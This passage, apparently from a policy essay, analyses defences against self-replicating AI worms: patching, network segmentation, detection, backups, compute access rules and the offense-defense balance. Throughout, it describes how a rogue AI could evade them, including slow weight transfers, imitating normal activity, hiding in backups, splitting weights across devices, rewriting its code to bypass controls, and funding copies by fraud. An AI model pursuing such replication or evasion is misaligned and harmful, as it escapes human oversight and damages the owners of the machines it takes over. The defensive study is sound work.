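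No worm has yet been both fast and adaptable. The fastest worms have relied on exploits that a patch can block, and worms that can get around a patch have spread slowly enough for people to respond. Patching after the fact would not stop a worm that combined speed with adaptability.

### Automatic updates, faster fixes and fewer flaws

Automating the installation of patches partly answers the objection that patching is too slow. Automatic updates already reach most machines on Windows Autopatch within a week, and much of the remaining delay is deliberate. Vendors release updates in stages to catch faults, and companies put off restarts to avoid interrupting work. They could shorten both delays in an emergency. Microsoft already releases some critical patches outside its monthly schedule, and it can install certain fixes without a restart.

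AI-written fixes help most with zero-days, because machines stay exposed until a patch exists. If AI cuts the time to write and test a fix from six weeks to a day, users are protected almost six weeks sooner, provided they install it promptly. Writing patches faster doesn't help when a patch already exists but hasn't been installed. Halstead and Righetti therefore expect models that are better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities to raise the risk of worms for roughly the first two weeks to three months after release, unless governments or companies speed up installation.

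Defenders have a more lasting advantage because they can search software for vulnerabilities before releasing it, while attackers usually have to wait until it is public. If the vendor has already used a comparable model to find and fix the vulnerabilities, there is no patch for attackers to study and no patch gap. Halstead and Righetti think the benefits would begin six to twelve months after suitable AI tools appear, as tested software replaces older versions. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, makes a similar forecast for Google, expecting code to become harder to exploit than ever after a "critical window of risk" while companies harden what they already have.

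Patching works only if vendors find the vulnerabilities that attackers would have found. A little evidence suggests that separate searches overlap. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* mentions that the maintainers of one program found and patched one of the competition's 18 real vulnerabilities at the same time as the AI systems did. One case in 18 over a few days is weak evidence of how much searches would overlap over a year. Attackers may also use different models or prompts and so find different flaws. And if AI leads companies to produce much more software, the total number of vulnerabilities could rise even as each program becomes safer.

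Some changes remove many vulnerabilities at once, so they work better than individual patches against attackers that adapt. Xiao and colleagues recommend rewriting critical components in memory-safe languages such as Rust, which prevent a large class of errors in how programs use memory. Windows 10 had more general protections of this kind than earlier versions, and Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 user whose machine WannaCry had compromised. In the example with five weaknesses, cutting each from 10% of machines to 1% would leave 5% of machines exposed, far fewer than closing one weakness completely.

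Defenders can also search their own networks the way a worm would. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm's design to find and fix weaknesses. Such a tool could find reused passwords and unsafe settings, which a vendor's patch doesn't address. But an organisation would have to give the tool wide access to its machines, and an attacker who took control of it would gain the same access.

### The costs of faster patching

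Any update can break something. The faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024 did enough damage to appear on Johansmeyer's list of major cyber events alongside WannaCry and NotPetya. Vendors reduce this risk by sending an update to a few machines first. If 1% of machines get it on the first day, a serious fault affects only that 1%, but the other 99% stay exposed for another day while attackers study the patch. When exploits took a month to write, the extra day added almost no risk. It adds more if an attacker can have an exploit within an hour, so vendors now have reason to shorten the test stage for the most dangerous vulnerabilities and keep it for the rest.

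AI-written fixes make it harder to choose between releasing patches quickly and reviewing them carefully. If AI produces ten times as many fixes and people review them no faster, either fixes will wait or some will go out with less review. A fix may also stop the crash that revealed a vulnerability without removing the underlying error, and releasing it would then direct attackers to a flaw that still exists. AI can help test fixes too, but a model that wrote a fix based on a wrong diagnosis may repeat the mistake when it checks the fix.

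Many devices cannot benefit from faster patching. Industrial controllers and medical equipment often run on fixed maintenance schedules, and their owners may be unable to take them offline. Vendors eventually stop supporting older products, and some makers of cheap home devices may never issue an update. For these machines the patch gap lasts until somebody replaces them, so their owners need defences that do not depend on patches. Faster patching elsewhere may even increase the danger to them, because every published patch can reveal a weakness that they share and will keep.

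Automatic updates are also a target, because an attacker who controls the update system can install malicious code on every customer's machines at once. NotPetya began this way in 2017, when its makers hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. Companies that had installed the update promptly were among the first victims. Attackers can also join the projects that write the software. In 2024, somebody using the name Jia Tan tried to plant a backdoor in XZ Utils, a tool that several versions of Linux include (Nextgov, *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity*, 2025). Jia Tan had worked on the project as a volunteer, in a community that assumed its contributors meant well. As maintainers accept more fixes from AI systems and strangers, they will have more code to check for such attempts.

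## Limiting spread on machines that have not been patched

Several defences can protect unpatched machines, even if nobody knows which vulnerability a worm uses. Each lowers at least one of the following: the chance that an attempted infection succeeds, the number of machines a copy can reach, the time a copy survives, and the damage it does. Lowering any of the first three reduces the reproduction number, and the fourth matters once an outbreak has happened.

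| Defence | What it mainly lowers | How an AI worm might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Safer defaults and memory-safe code | Chance of infection | Use another weakness, or combine several |
| Email filtering | Chance of infection | Write a different, convincing message to each person |
| Dividing networks into segments | Machines reachable | Find a machine that connects two segments |
| Strong authentication | Machines reachable | Take over a session that somebody has already opened |
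| Detection by behaviour | Time a copy survives | Work slowly and imitate normal activity |
| Offline backups | Damage | Hide until the backups contain it too |

### Fewer ways in

WannaCry spread through SMBv1, a file-sharing protocol from 1983. Many of the vulnerable machines accepted SMBv1 connections from anywhere on the internet. If they had blocked these connections by default, WannaCry could not have reached them from outside, even if they were unpatched. The same setting would have protected them against every other flaw in SMBv1, including unknown ones. It should work equally well against an AI worm, because a worm has to connect to a service to exploit it. Memory-safe code also removes many unknown flaws at once, but it requires installing new software, so it does little for old devices.

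Email filtering had a large effect on earlier worms. On Halstead and Righetti's list of major worms, ten of the 13 released by 2004 spread at least partly by email, but only one of the four released later did (Storm Worm). Even an imperfect filter can have this effect. Suppose an infected computer emails a worm to 50 people and 5% of them open it, giving a reproduction number of 2.5. A filter that stops 90% of the messages lowers that to 0.25, and even one that stops just over 60% would end the outbreak. Microsoft's figure of more than 90% was for spam in general, and its filter may have caught a smaller share of worm messages, since these often came from people the recipient knew. An AI worm could make filtering harder by writing to each person about something they had recently discussed.

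Windows 10 is the best-known case of an operating system that resisted a worm. Microsoft's *A worthy upgrade* (2018) attributes its resistance to WannaCry to built-in protections, such as one that puts the system's core code at unpredictable places in memory, where an exploit cannot easily find it. But Microsoft was promoting the upgrade, and many Windows 10 machines were probably safe anyway because it had released a patch two months before the attack. The US National Security Agency had also developed the exploit by 2012, three years before Windows 10 came out, so even if the protections stopped it, they might not stop one written for the new system. Microsoft also reported that Windows 7 devices were 3.4 times as likely to encounter ransomware as Windows 10 devices, but this figure counts attacks its software blocked or detected, not successful infections.

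The exploits that attackers now need are better evidence. Halstead and Righetti think it would probably take a chain of three or four exploits today to do what that single exploit did in 2017. The exploit broker Crowdfense also raised its highest offer from $3 million in 2019 to $7 million, although part of the increase may be because attackers can now make more money.

Layers of protection make a machine harder to compromise because an attacker has to get past every one. But small improvements in the attacker's chance of passing each layer compound, as they do for the steps of replication, so layers that look very strong against one generation of models may be much weaker against the next.

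### Barriers between machines

NotPetya spread within networks but not between them over the internet. This largely confined it to organisations that used the Ukrainian accounting software that first delivered it. Inside those organisations it spread with little to stop it, infecting 90% of the computers at one Ukrainian bank and every Windows system in an American hospital network. The shipping company Maersk had the accounting software on a single computer in its Ukrainian operation. But at its Copenhagen headquarters, only eight of 3,492 computers still worked after the attack, according to Adam Banks, its former head of information security, in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025).

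Segmentation means dividing a network into groups of machines and allowing only necessary traffic between them. Whether it contains a worm depends on how often the worm crosses from one segment to another:

*segments infected by each infected segment = machines per segment × chance that each machine's copy crosses*

Suppose a company divides 10,000 machines into 50 segments of 200, and a worm infects every machine in any segment it enters. If each copy has a one in 250 chance of getting into another segment, each infected segment infects 0.8 others on average, and the outbreak dies out after about five segments, or 1,000 machines. If an AI worm is better at crossing between segments and the chance is one in 150, each infected segment infects 1.3 others on average, and the worm can spread through much of the company. Halving the size of the segments would bring that average back below one.

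The barriers have to be in place before an attack. NotPetya crippled Maersk's network within seven minutes and did most of its damage within an hour, according to Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world's largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*. Shutting the network down took six to eight hours, according to Banks. Gruetzemacher (*AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, 2026) proposes automatic "circuit breakers", similar to the rules that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. He recommends them mainly for accidents, and prefers deliberate, gradually escalating measures against a hostile AI. Maersk's experience suggests that companies need automatic barriers against hostile worms too, although an attacker might trip them deliberately to halt a company's work.

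Segmentation does little to stop a worm that has passwords for machines in other segments. NotPetya used Mimikatz, a freely available tool, to take passwords from the memory of infected machines. It then used those passwords to log in to other machines, so it could infect even fully patched ones. One unpatched computer could endanger a whole network if an administrator had recently logged in to it.

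Strong authentication limits what an attacker can do with a stolen password. A company can require a second proof of identity, such as a physical key, and give each administrator's account access to only a few machines. It can also make passwords harder to steal. Microsoft said that Credential Guard, a feature of Windows 10, can prevent the kind of theft NotPetya relied on. These measures matter more against an AI worm, because a language model can search documents and messages for passwords or guess new ones from old ones. Bad Rabbit, a worm from October 2017, tried a fixed list of user names and passwords. But if somebody has already logged in to a machine, a worm there may be able to use the open session without a password.

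Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, argues that "simple isolation and segmentation goes a long way" against both human and AI attackers. He also thought AI replication extremely unlikely in the short to medium term, partly because no model could then exploit systems well enough. Models have since improved so much that this reason no longer holds, but the argument for isolation does not depend on it, since even a very capable attacker needs a route to its target. Most networks have exceptions to this isolation, such as backup servers and administrators' computers that connect to many segments, and an AI worm that studies a network would look for them. Rohlf also credits the decline of worms partly to the growing variety of systems on the internet, but variety protects less well against a worm that can choose a different method for each machine.

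### Detection by behaviour

Traditional antivirus software compares files with known malware, so it often misses new worms. Behavioural detection looks for unusual activity, such as an office computer that suddenly scans the whole network. Halstead and Righetti think such systems may limit even worms that use zero-days. But their estimates exclude worms that rewrite their own code, which an AI worm could do.

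Microsoft says that during the Bad Rabbit outbreak its antivirus service identified the worm as malware, without human help, 14 minutes after first encountering it. That would have been too late for a network that a worm could cripple in seven minutes, but early enough to protect most others. The service could apply that identification to other machines because the worm was the same everywhere. If a worm wrote new code for each machine, the service might have to identify it again each time. However, each AI copy in Palisade's laboratory took most of an hour, which would leave time to interrupt it.

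An AI worm could also work slowly to avoid attention. Suppose that defenders have a fixed chance of noticing each attempt to infect another machine, and remove the copy as soon as they notice one. If that chance is one in ten, a copy makes ten attempts on average before they remove it. In general,

*R = chance that an attempt succeeds ÷ chance that defenders notice it*

Under this formula, an outbreak dies out if defenders are more likely to notice an attempt than the attempt is to succeed, regardless of the worm's speed. Defenders have to notice more than 9% of all attempts if 9% succeed, and more than 81% if 81% succeed. Preventive measures that halve the success rate therefore also halve the share of attempts that defenders need to notice. In practice, a slow worm may be harder to notice, since many alarms respond to bursts of activity. The laboratory experiments give no estimate of how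 likely defenders are to notice an attempt.

False alarms limit how sensitive a detector can be. Maersk had about 65,000 user devices, so a detector that wrongly flagged one in a thousand each day would flag 65. Disconnecting them automatically would leave 65 people a day unable to work, but having staff check each alarm first would give a fast worm time to spread. Nouri (2025) argues in *To defend against malicious AI* that AI trained on a system's normal activity could contain attacks before people notice them, and wants governments to help small utilities, schools and local authorities use it. This is plausible, but he offers no test results for networks under attack by AI. He also warns that developers would have to protect these systems against tampering, because they would sit deep inside critical infrastructure.

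Replicating AI should be easier to notice than an ordinary worm when it has to move large weights and run the model. A 119-gigabyte transfer to an accounting server would look strange, as would a graphics processor working all night in an empty office. But the AI could stretch the transfer over ten days, at about 1.1 megabits per second, which is less than many video streams use.

Transfers of small models are harder to notice, since some are no bigger than many software updates. A copy that carries no weights avoids this transfer, but it has to communicate with a machine running the model. Defenders who noticed that traffic could trace it to the machine and disconnect many copies at once. Detection should therefore work best against large models on ordinary office networks, and it will become less effective as small models improve.

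### Offline backups and Maersk's recovery

Backups can greatly reduce the damage from an infection, though they do not prevent one. Maersk kept its directory of user accounts and permissions on servers called domain controllers. Bekker (2018) explains in *Bekker's Blog* that these servers backed one another up, and that nobody had planned for losing all of them at once. NotPetya wiped every one except a server in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected before the attack. Banks places the server in Lagos, Nigeria, and says the company flew its hard drive out on the corporate jet. He estimates that this shortened the recovery by up to four weeks.

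Maersk also had backups of its data on systems that NotPetya did not infect, but the worm did infect the server that held their index. Maersk took three months to get fully back online, with 10,000 extra people from Deloitte and IBM. Banks put the cost of the attack and recovery at $700 million, excluding lost revenue. Copies that update one another over a network protect against a broken server, but a worm can destroy them all. A company needs at least one copy that cannot be reached over the network, and that copy must include the accounts, indexes and installation files that staff need to restore everything else.

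An AI worm cannot erase a disconnected disk either, but it could wait before doing any damage. If a company keeps backups for 30 days and the worm hides for 60, every backup may contain it. Reinstalling programs from a clean source and restoring only the data reduces this risk. Backups do not help with stolen information, and they matter less if an AI only uses a machine's computing power and leaves its files intact.

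### Home devices

Most of these defences depend on a network administrator, and homes rarely have one. A television, a laptop and a camera often share one network with no barriers between them.

The most promising measures are therefore those that need nothing from the owner. A manufacturer can close unnecessary connections and give each device its own password, although it may not do so unless the law requires it. A home router could block cheap devices from communicating with one another. Internet providers could also look for unusual uploads and disconnect infected devices. If a worm's infections double every three days and would otherwise last six months, providers would have to disconnect infected devices within about four days on average to stop it. That may be feasible for a worm that sends very large files, but many homes also upload photographs and video, so providers would have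 to avoid disconnecting innocent customers.

### When some copies cannot be found

Gruetzemacher considers what to do if AI systems are already operating outside anyone's control. He separates incidents in which regaining control is "extremely costly" from those in which it is "impossible". In the first kind, the authorities would contain the AI by cutting it off from things it needs, such as data centres, networks or electricity, and then neutralise it by removing the AI itself. If they lift the restrictions before neutralising it, the incident can start again. He also suggests that a restriction is justified only when the incident threatens roughly as much harm as the restriction would cause.

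One of his scenarios is a swarm of replicating agents on cloud servers and consumer devices. Each agent is modestly capable, but together they are hard to eradicate. Governments can order a data centre to shut down, but they have no comparable control over millions of televisions. An AI could also divide its weights among such devices and leave a small program to monitor the news, then reassemble and restart the model when the authorities appeared to be relaxing their restrictions. This is speculative, and an AI would need access to a great many devices, but it shows why a network that seems inactive may still contain copies.

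Gruetzemacher sees two ways to be nearly certain of safety if the authorities cannot find every copy: leave some restrictions in place indefinitely, or replace the affected hardware. He thinks governments would be unlikely to do either unless the damage had come close to threatening human existence. For most outbreaks, either measure would cost far more than the damage the remaining copies could cause.

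An easier goal is to keep the reproduction number below one, so that any surviving copies cannot start another large outbreak. A number well below one ends the outbreak much sooner and limits later infections. Suppose a million machines are infected and each copy survives for ten days on average. With a reproduction number of 0.9, the number of infected machines halves about every 69 days, and the outbreak takes nearly four years to die out. At 0.5, it takes about nine months. If a dormant copy then becomes active, it leads to about ten infections at 0.9 and two at 0.5, counting its own.

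People have tolerated leftover copies of worms such as Conficker, but those copies could not invent new ways to spread. A leftover AI that learned of new vulnerabilities could raise the reproduction number back above one, so defenders would have to keep improving their systems for as long as copies might remain.

Gruetzemacher proposes preventing the "impossible" cases through resilience. For example, people should be able to shut down power stations by physical means that no cyberattack can override, and robots should stop working unless their hardware regularly receives authorisation from people. He also wants governments to secure supplies of food, medicine and electricity, because officials will hesitate to shut down a network if doing so could starve people. He thinks these measures are politically easier to achieve than a pause in AI development. But he expects that identifying every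 scenario to guard against would take significant resources, and he is unsure which organisation could manage it.

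## Controlling access to the hardware an AI needs

To replicate, an AI needs access to computers powerful enough to run it, and computers that can run a capable model are much scarcer than computers with vulnerabilities. A classic worm such as SQL Slammer, which was only 376 bytes long, could run on any computer it could break into. If companies and governments control who uses the more powerful computers, they may be able to stop an AI from multiplying even when it can break into many others.

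Compute access controls share features with both strategies. They rely on legal duties, as a prohibition does, but the duties fall on the companies that own or rent out hardware. They also deny the AI something it needs, so they work, like hardening, even if the attacker does not fear punishment. This matters for AI agents because, as Rohlf put it in 2024, "There is no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers."

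### How much memory a copy needs

For a model to run at a useful speed, its weights have to fit in memory. The space they need is

*memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per weight ÷ 8*

Developers often publish weights at 16 bits each. Rounding them to 4 bits makes the model a quarter of the size and somewhat less accurate.

| Parameters | At 16 bits | Hardware with enough memory | At 4 bits | Hardware with enough memory |
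|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 18 GB | Gaming graphics card with 24 GB | 4.5 GB | Laptop or graphics card with 8 GB |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | One data-centre GPU with 80 GB | 13.5 GB | Gaming graphics card with 24 GB |
| 400 billion | 800 GB | More than one server with eight 80 GB GPUs | 200 GB | Three 80 GB GPUs, or a workstation with 256 GB |

These figures are minimums, since a model also needs memory for the text it is working on. Compressed files tend to be larger than the formula predicts because they keep some weights at higher precision. The 1-billion-parameter model that Saxton ran at home should take up 500 megabytes at 4 bits, but its file was 768 megabytes.

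Speed is a separate limit. To write each token, a processor has to read all the weights it uses for that token, so for a single task

*most tokens per second = memory speed ÷ size of the weights used*

Saxton's board generated 13 tokens a second, so it must have read about 10 gigabytes a second from memory. An A100, the type of data-centre GPU that ran the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model in Palisade's tests, reads about 2,000 gigabytes a second, enough to generate up to 37 tokens a second with that model at 16 bits per parameter. A device as slow as Saxton's would generate less than one token a second with the same model, even at 4 bits per parameter and with enough memory to hold it.

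### Five kinds of control

The first control is an identity check. Before renting out a machine, a cloud provider confirms who the customer is, as a bank does before opening an account. An AI would then need a stolen identity or a person willing to act for it. Criminals can buy stolen identities, so checks will not keep everyone out, but they make each new account more expensive and leave a trail for investigators.

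Providers can also watch for unusual workloads and payments, such as dozens of new accounts that all pay from one cryptocurrency wallet and start the same model. But nearly all customers are legitimate, so most of the accounts flagged would be too. Suppose a provider has 100,000 customers, 20 of which are rogue AIs, and its detector catches 90% of the rogues but also flags 1% of everyone else. The detector would flag about 1,018 accounts, 18 of them rogue. Cutting them all off would be unacceptable, but the provider could ask the account holders for further proof of identity.

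Once a provider is confident that a replicating AI is using an account, it can close the account and erase the machine. This achieves little if the AI has money left and can open an account with a competitor, so providers would have to share the payment details and network addresses of accounts they close. They would need legal permission to share customer data, and a way for customers to appeal, since one provider's mistake could lock a customer out of all of them.

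Cutting off access works best against agents that rely on an outside service to run their language model. *Personality self-replicators* describes agents that consist of a few text files and an open-source program, and that query a model hosted elsewhere. Such an agent can copy itself almost as easily as a classic worm because it doesn't have to move any model weights. But the company that runs the model can stop every copy that uses its service, if it can tell them apart from ordinary customers. The agents could survive by switching to an open-weight model on somebody else's hardware.

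Data centres also have to keep intruders off their accelerators (GPUs and similar chips). In experiments by Guan and colleagues, a worm several times rewrote its own code after a failed attack, in some cases to get around security controls on the machine. The researchers concluded that no safeguard within an agent's reach can contain it, so they enforced their limits from the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines from outside. Data centres could do the same. A worm with administrator rights inside a virtual machine can switch off any monitoring there, but it would have to break out of the virtual machine before it could switch off monitoring in the hypervisor.

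The last control is to limit downloads of weights. A website such as Hugging Face could require an account for large models and refuse requests from machines known to be infected. This would have stopped only a minority of the copies in Palisade's tests, because Air and colleagues found that in most successful runs the agent copied the weights directly from the machine it was on. The agents that downloaded weights were most often running on Opus 4.6, a closed model. Download limits may therefore work better against a closed model looking for weights to install than against an open-weight model that is already spreading.

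### What the law requires

In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. President Biden extended the plan in October 2023 to foreign companies that resell American cloud services. His order also called for reports on foreign customers who train large AI models, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024). The Commerce Department (2024) proposed a rule covering both orders in January 2024. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, still listed the rule as proposed in an entry based on a March 2025 copy (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*). By then Trump had revoked Biden's order, which removed part of the rule's legal basis.

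The identity checks in this proposal would make it harder for a replicating AI to rent hardware, but the reports would probably not cover it, because they concern customers who train large models. An AI that copies itself only has to run an already-trained model.

Export controls, a second route to the same goal, restrict where American chips may go, but for years they did not cover renting the chips remotely. As Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could generally still use one over the internet, for example in a data centre in Southeast Asia. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate such access. It passed the House in January 2026 and was pending in the Senate in July. The IAPS policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate's version defines cloud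 services too narrowly.

The department has since acted without waiting for the bill. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence for advanced chips that go into data centres providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. V³ Aware's *Trump administration issues end-user ID rule for overseas data centers* describes it as an identification rule, and data centres will have to find out where their customers are based to know whether they need a licence.

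This rule could give overseas data centres their first strong reason to check customers, but the Commerce Department's export control agency says the rule's purpose is to stop countries from getting around export restrictions (BIS, 2026). It targets Chinese companies using significant computing power, so it would be unlikely to cover an AI that rents one GPU at a time under a stolen Canadian identity.

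In 2022 India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued a broader rule, ordering data centres and cloud providers to record customers' validated names and addresses and their purpose in renting, and to keep the records for five years. But countries have no common standard, and a replicating AI can choose the provider with the weakest checks. The Decoder reported that Palisade's chain crossed three continents, which the team called a jurisdictional nightmare for anyone trying to shut down a rogue agent.

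### Rented hardware

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, analysed how AI agents might run on hardware they pay for or steal in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). Air and colleagues credit it with defining agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct threat. In METR's account, an AI gets hold of its weights and makes money, for instance by tricking companies into paying false invoices. It spends the money on more copies and spreads them over many hidden clusters of machines so that the authorities cannot shut them all down. METR found no decisive barrier to a large population of such agents.

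Rohlf reached a more sceptical conclusion a month earlier, although he did not think the cost of renting hardware alone would stop an AI. He thought freelance work could pay for the hardware to run copies, but probably not to train new models. A single bug bounty, a company's reward for reporting a vulnerability, might cover several months. Crime would pay far more. Rohlf put the average ransomware payment in 2024 at about $5 million, enough to rent 380 A100 GPUs for a year at $1.50 an hour each. He doubted that AI would soon be able to earn that much on its own, or break into enough machines to avoid needing the money. He also expected the infrastructure around AI agents to keep them contained.

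Later experiments showed that AIs can break into at least weakly defended machines. They do not show that an AI can earn money, open accounts and pay for its own copies over several months, because Palisade's researchers rented the machines for their agents and Guan's worm stole what it needed.

A security expert told Live Science that it was "not currently feasible" for a model as powerful as Mythos to replicate, because of the resources it would need. That is probably right for now, since few machines could hold such a model, but the argument is much weaker for a model with 27 billion parameters.

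If an AI can earn money, provider controls can still decide whether its numbers grow. Suppose each copy saves its profits to pay for new ones until the provider closes its account. Then

*new copies per copy = daily profit × days before cut-off ÷ cost of setting up a copy*

The reproduction number for rented hardware is the number of new copies each copy can pay for before its account is closed. If a copy earns $60 a day and pays $36 in rent, it makes a daily profit of $24. If a new account costs $100, including a stolen identity, and lasts 30 days, each copy can pay for about seven others. Providers could push the number just below one by closing accounts within four days or by raising the cost of a new account to $750. They could also combine the two, since closing accounts at ten days and raising the cost to $250 gives 0.96.

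These invented figures show why imperfect checks can be worthwhile, and also how they could fail. If one copy extorted $5 million, the whole population could rent hardware with it for years, even if each account cost $750 and lasted four days. Controls on renting therefore depend partly on controls on payments, since the AI has to hold the money somewhere and get a provider to accept it.

### Hijacked data-centre hardware

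An AI can avoid a cloud provider's identity checks by breaking into a GPU server rented by a real company that has already passed them. If the AI also steals the company's cloud password, it can rent more machines in the company's name, and the first sign of trouble may be a large bill. Spending limits would make this harder, as would calling the customer before allowing a sudden increase in usage.

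Guan and colleagues built their worm for this route. It needed one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory to hold its model, and they note that manufacturers have shipped millions of GPUs in the classes they used. Many of these GPUs belong to universities and companies that run their own servers, so no cloud provider can notice an unusual workload.

Yet the need for GPUs gives defenders an opportunity. Suppose that 2% of the machines a worm can reach have a suitable GPU, and that each infected GPU machine directs break-ins on 40 others, chosen at random, before somebody cleans it. Those break-ins add only 0.8 GPU machines on average. The worm may still infect thousands of ordinary computers, but it will run out of GPU machines to direct its break-ins. A company can achieve this by protecting its GPU servers especially well and keeping them in a network segment that office computers cannot reach,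 which is much less work than protecting every computer equally. However, a worm would deliberately look for GPU machines, so the company should aim for an average well below 0.8.

Defenders also need to clean the GPU machines at about the same time, because surviving copies could infect a cleaned machine again.

AI companies have the most suitable hardware, and their own models already run on it. METR concluded in a 2026 report, which Wiblin discusses, that models now have the means, motive and opportunity to operate small rogue deployments inside these companies. Customer checks and export rules don't apply to a company's use of its own chips, so the company would have to keep its own record of which model runs on which machine and who approved it, in a system its models cannot alter.

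The effect of each control depends heavily on where the AI gets its hardware:

| Control | Rented hardware | Hijacked data-centre hardware | Hijacked home devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Raise the cost of each copy | No effect | No effect |
| Monitoring of workloads and payments | Can expose linked accounts | Can expose a sudden change in use | Only the internet provider sees traffic |
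| Cut-off and information-sharing | Strong if providers cooperate | Works if owners act together | Slow, one household at a time |
| Accelerator security | No effect, since the customer has access | Strong | No effect |
| Download limits | Some delay | Some delay | Some delay |

### Hijacked home devices

Home devices escape nearly all these controls because nobody rents them out and no company can shut them all down. But a copy spread over 15 television boxes, as in Zhou and Freeman's test, would take about three seconds to produce each word. A network of hijacked boxes as large as Kimwolf, with two million devices, could run about 133,000 such copies. They might be useful for sending fraudulent messages, which aren't urgent, but not for an attack in which defenders respond within minutes.

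Setting up the copies is slow too. Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) reports estimates of 28 to 51 hours to prepare devices when a 9-billion-parameter model controls the process, and 71 to 150 hours with the 26-billion-parameter Gemma model. This gives researchers time to catch a copy with a honeypot, a machine left open as bait. Red Code also reports that advice from a stronger closed model, Opus 4.8, did not measurably change the smaller model's success, so cutting the worm off from closed models might not slow it down.

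Splitting a model among many devices also makes it fragile. If each of 15 devices is connected 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 are available together 86% of the time. At 95% each, this falls to 46%. People switch off televisions and restart routers, so a worm would need spare devices in every group and would have to replace missing ones faster than they disappeared.

Replicating AI could also run on gaming computers in people's homes. A gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory can hold a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits and read about 1,000 gigabytes a second, enough to write up to 74 tokens a second. One such card is nearly 200 times as fast as the 15 television boxes, and no cloud provider controls it. Gaming computers are harder to break into than a box with an open port because most of them run a recent version of Windows that updates itself. Governments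 could try to register these cards, but millions of people already own one. Keeping replicating AI off them will depend mainly on patching and on software that detects unauthorized use of the card.

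## Whether defenders get powerful AI before attackers

Patching protects a machine only if somebody finds and fixes its vulnerabilities before an attacker uses them, and AI speeds up the search for both sides. Many advocates of hardening accept defence dominance, the view that progress in a technology helps defenders more than attackers in the end. Some worry about the period before then, and want vetted defenders to get early access to each powerful model.

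### Why defenders might win in the end

The argument for defence dominance starts from the claim that any program contains a finite number of vulnerabilities. The program's developer can search for them before release, and once users have installed a fix, attackers can't exploit that vulnerability. If AI makes searching easy and thorough enough, developers should eventually find nearly all the vulnerabilities, leaving attackers very few to exploit.

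*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) includes a model of vulnerability discovery in which growing investment by both sides can favour attackers at first and defenders later. AI works much like extra investment, because it lets both sides search more for the same money.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose that a program has *N* vulnerabilities, that attackers find a share *a* of them, and that defenders independently find and fix a share *d* before anyone attacks. Then

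*vulnerabilities open to attackers = N × a × (1 − d)*

The table assumes that both sides find the same share. The last column is for a program with only five vulnerabilities that a worm could use.

| Share each side finds | Open to attackers, out of 100 | Chance that attackers have at least one of the five |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 5% |
| 10% | 9 | 38% |
| 50% | 25 | 76% |
| 90% | 9 | 38% |
| 99% | 1 | 5% |

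When attackers and defenders each find only a small share of the vulnerabilities, they rarely find the same ones, so better tools mostly give attackers vulnerabilities that defenders don't know about. Once each side finds more than half, defenders have already fixed most of what attackers discover.

For this to happen, defenders have to search for vulnerabilities about as well as attackers do. They also have to get their fixes installed, because a vulnerability stays open until it is fixed. And developers must not add new flaws faster than defenders can remove old ones. Defenders do better than the table suggests if both sides tend to find the same vulnerabilities, which Halstead and Righetti think automation may make more likely.

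*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) objects that AI is often "offense dominant", since an attacker needs only one vulnerability that defenders have overlooked. The objection is strong when there are many vulnerabilities. If a program had 100 that a worm could use and each side found 99% of them, attackers would have a 63% chance of knowing at least one that defenders had missed. With only five, the chance would be 5%. The case for defence dominance is therefore better for the rare, powerful vulnerabilities behind worms such as WannaCry than for ordinary ones.

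It is also unclear whether anyone can come close to finding them all. In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, Lohn and Jackson describe the rate of discovery after a time *t* as

*discoveries per week = C × t^(−α)*

where *C* is the initial rate and *α* measures how quickly the search dries up. With an *α* above one, the total levels off. Below one, it keeps growing. Simple automated testing had an *α* of two to four, but people hunting for rewards had one of about 0.4. With Lohn and Jackson's figures for people, who start at about six a week, the searchers would still find roughly one new vulnerability every two weeks after ten years. Lohn and Jackson accept that the real number must be finite, but they saw no sign that people were near the limit. They warn that a more creative search tool could backfire by continually supplying vulnerabilities for defenders to manage and attackers to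 exploit.

In a more recent example, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Fixing every vulnerability that one model can find does not make a program safe from the next model. Mythos has a successor that is better at finding vulnerabilities, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. Defenders may therefore need to get each new generation of models before attackers do.

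### What decides the balance

Lohn and Jackson also modelled the race between exploits and patches for vulnerabilities that become public before a patch exists. In their model, the share of systems that attackers can exploit peaks at 41% after 55 days and is still 8.5% after a year. Writing exploits instantly makes this much worse. Writing patches instantly helps only slightly, and less than installing them five times as fast.

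*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and considers how AI might change each. For example, defenders design the network that an attacker has to cross and can monitor it, while attackers choose when to strike and can tolerate unreliable tools better than a company whose defences must not interrupt its work. Lohn concludes that there is no single answer to which side AI will favour.

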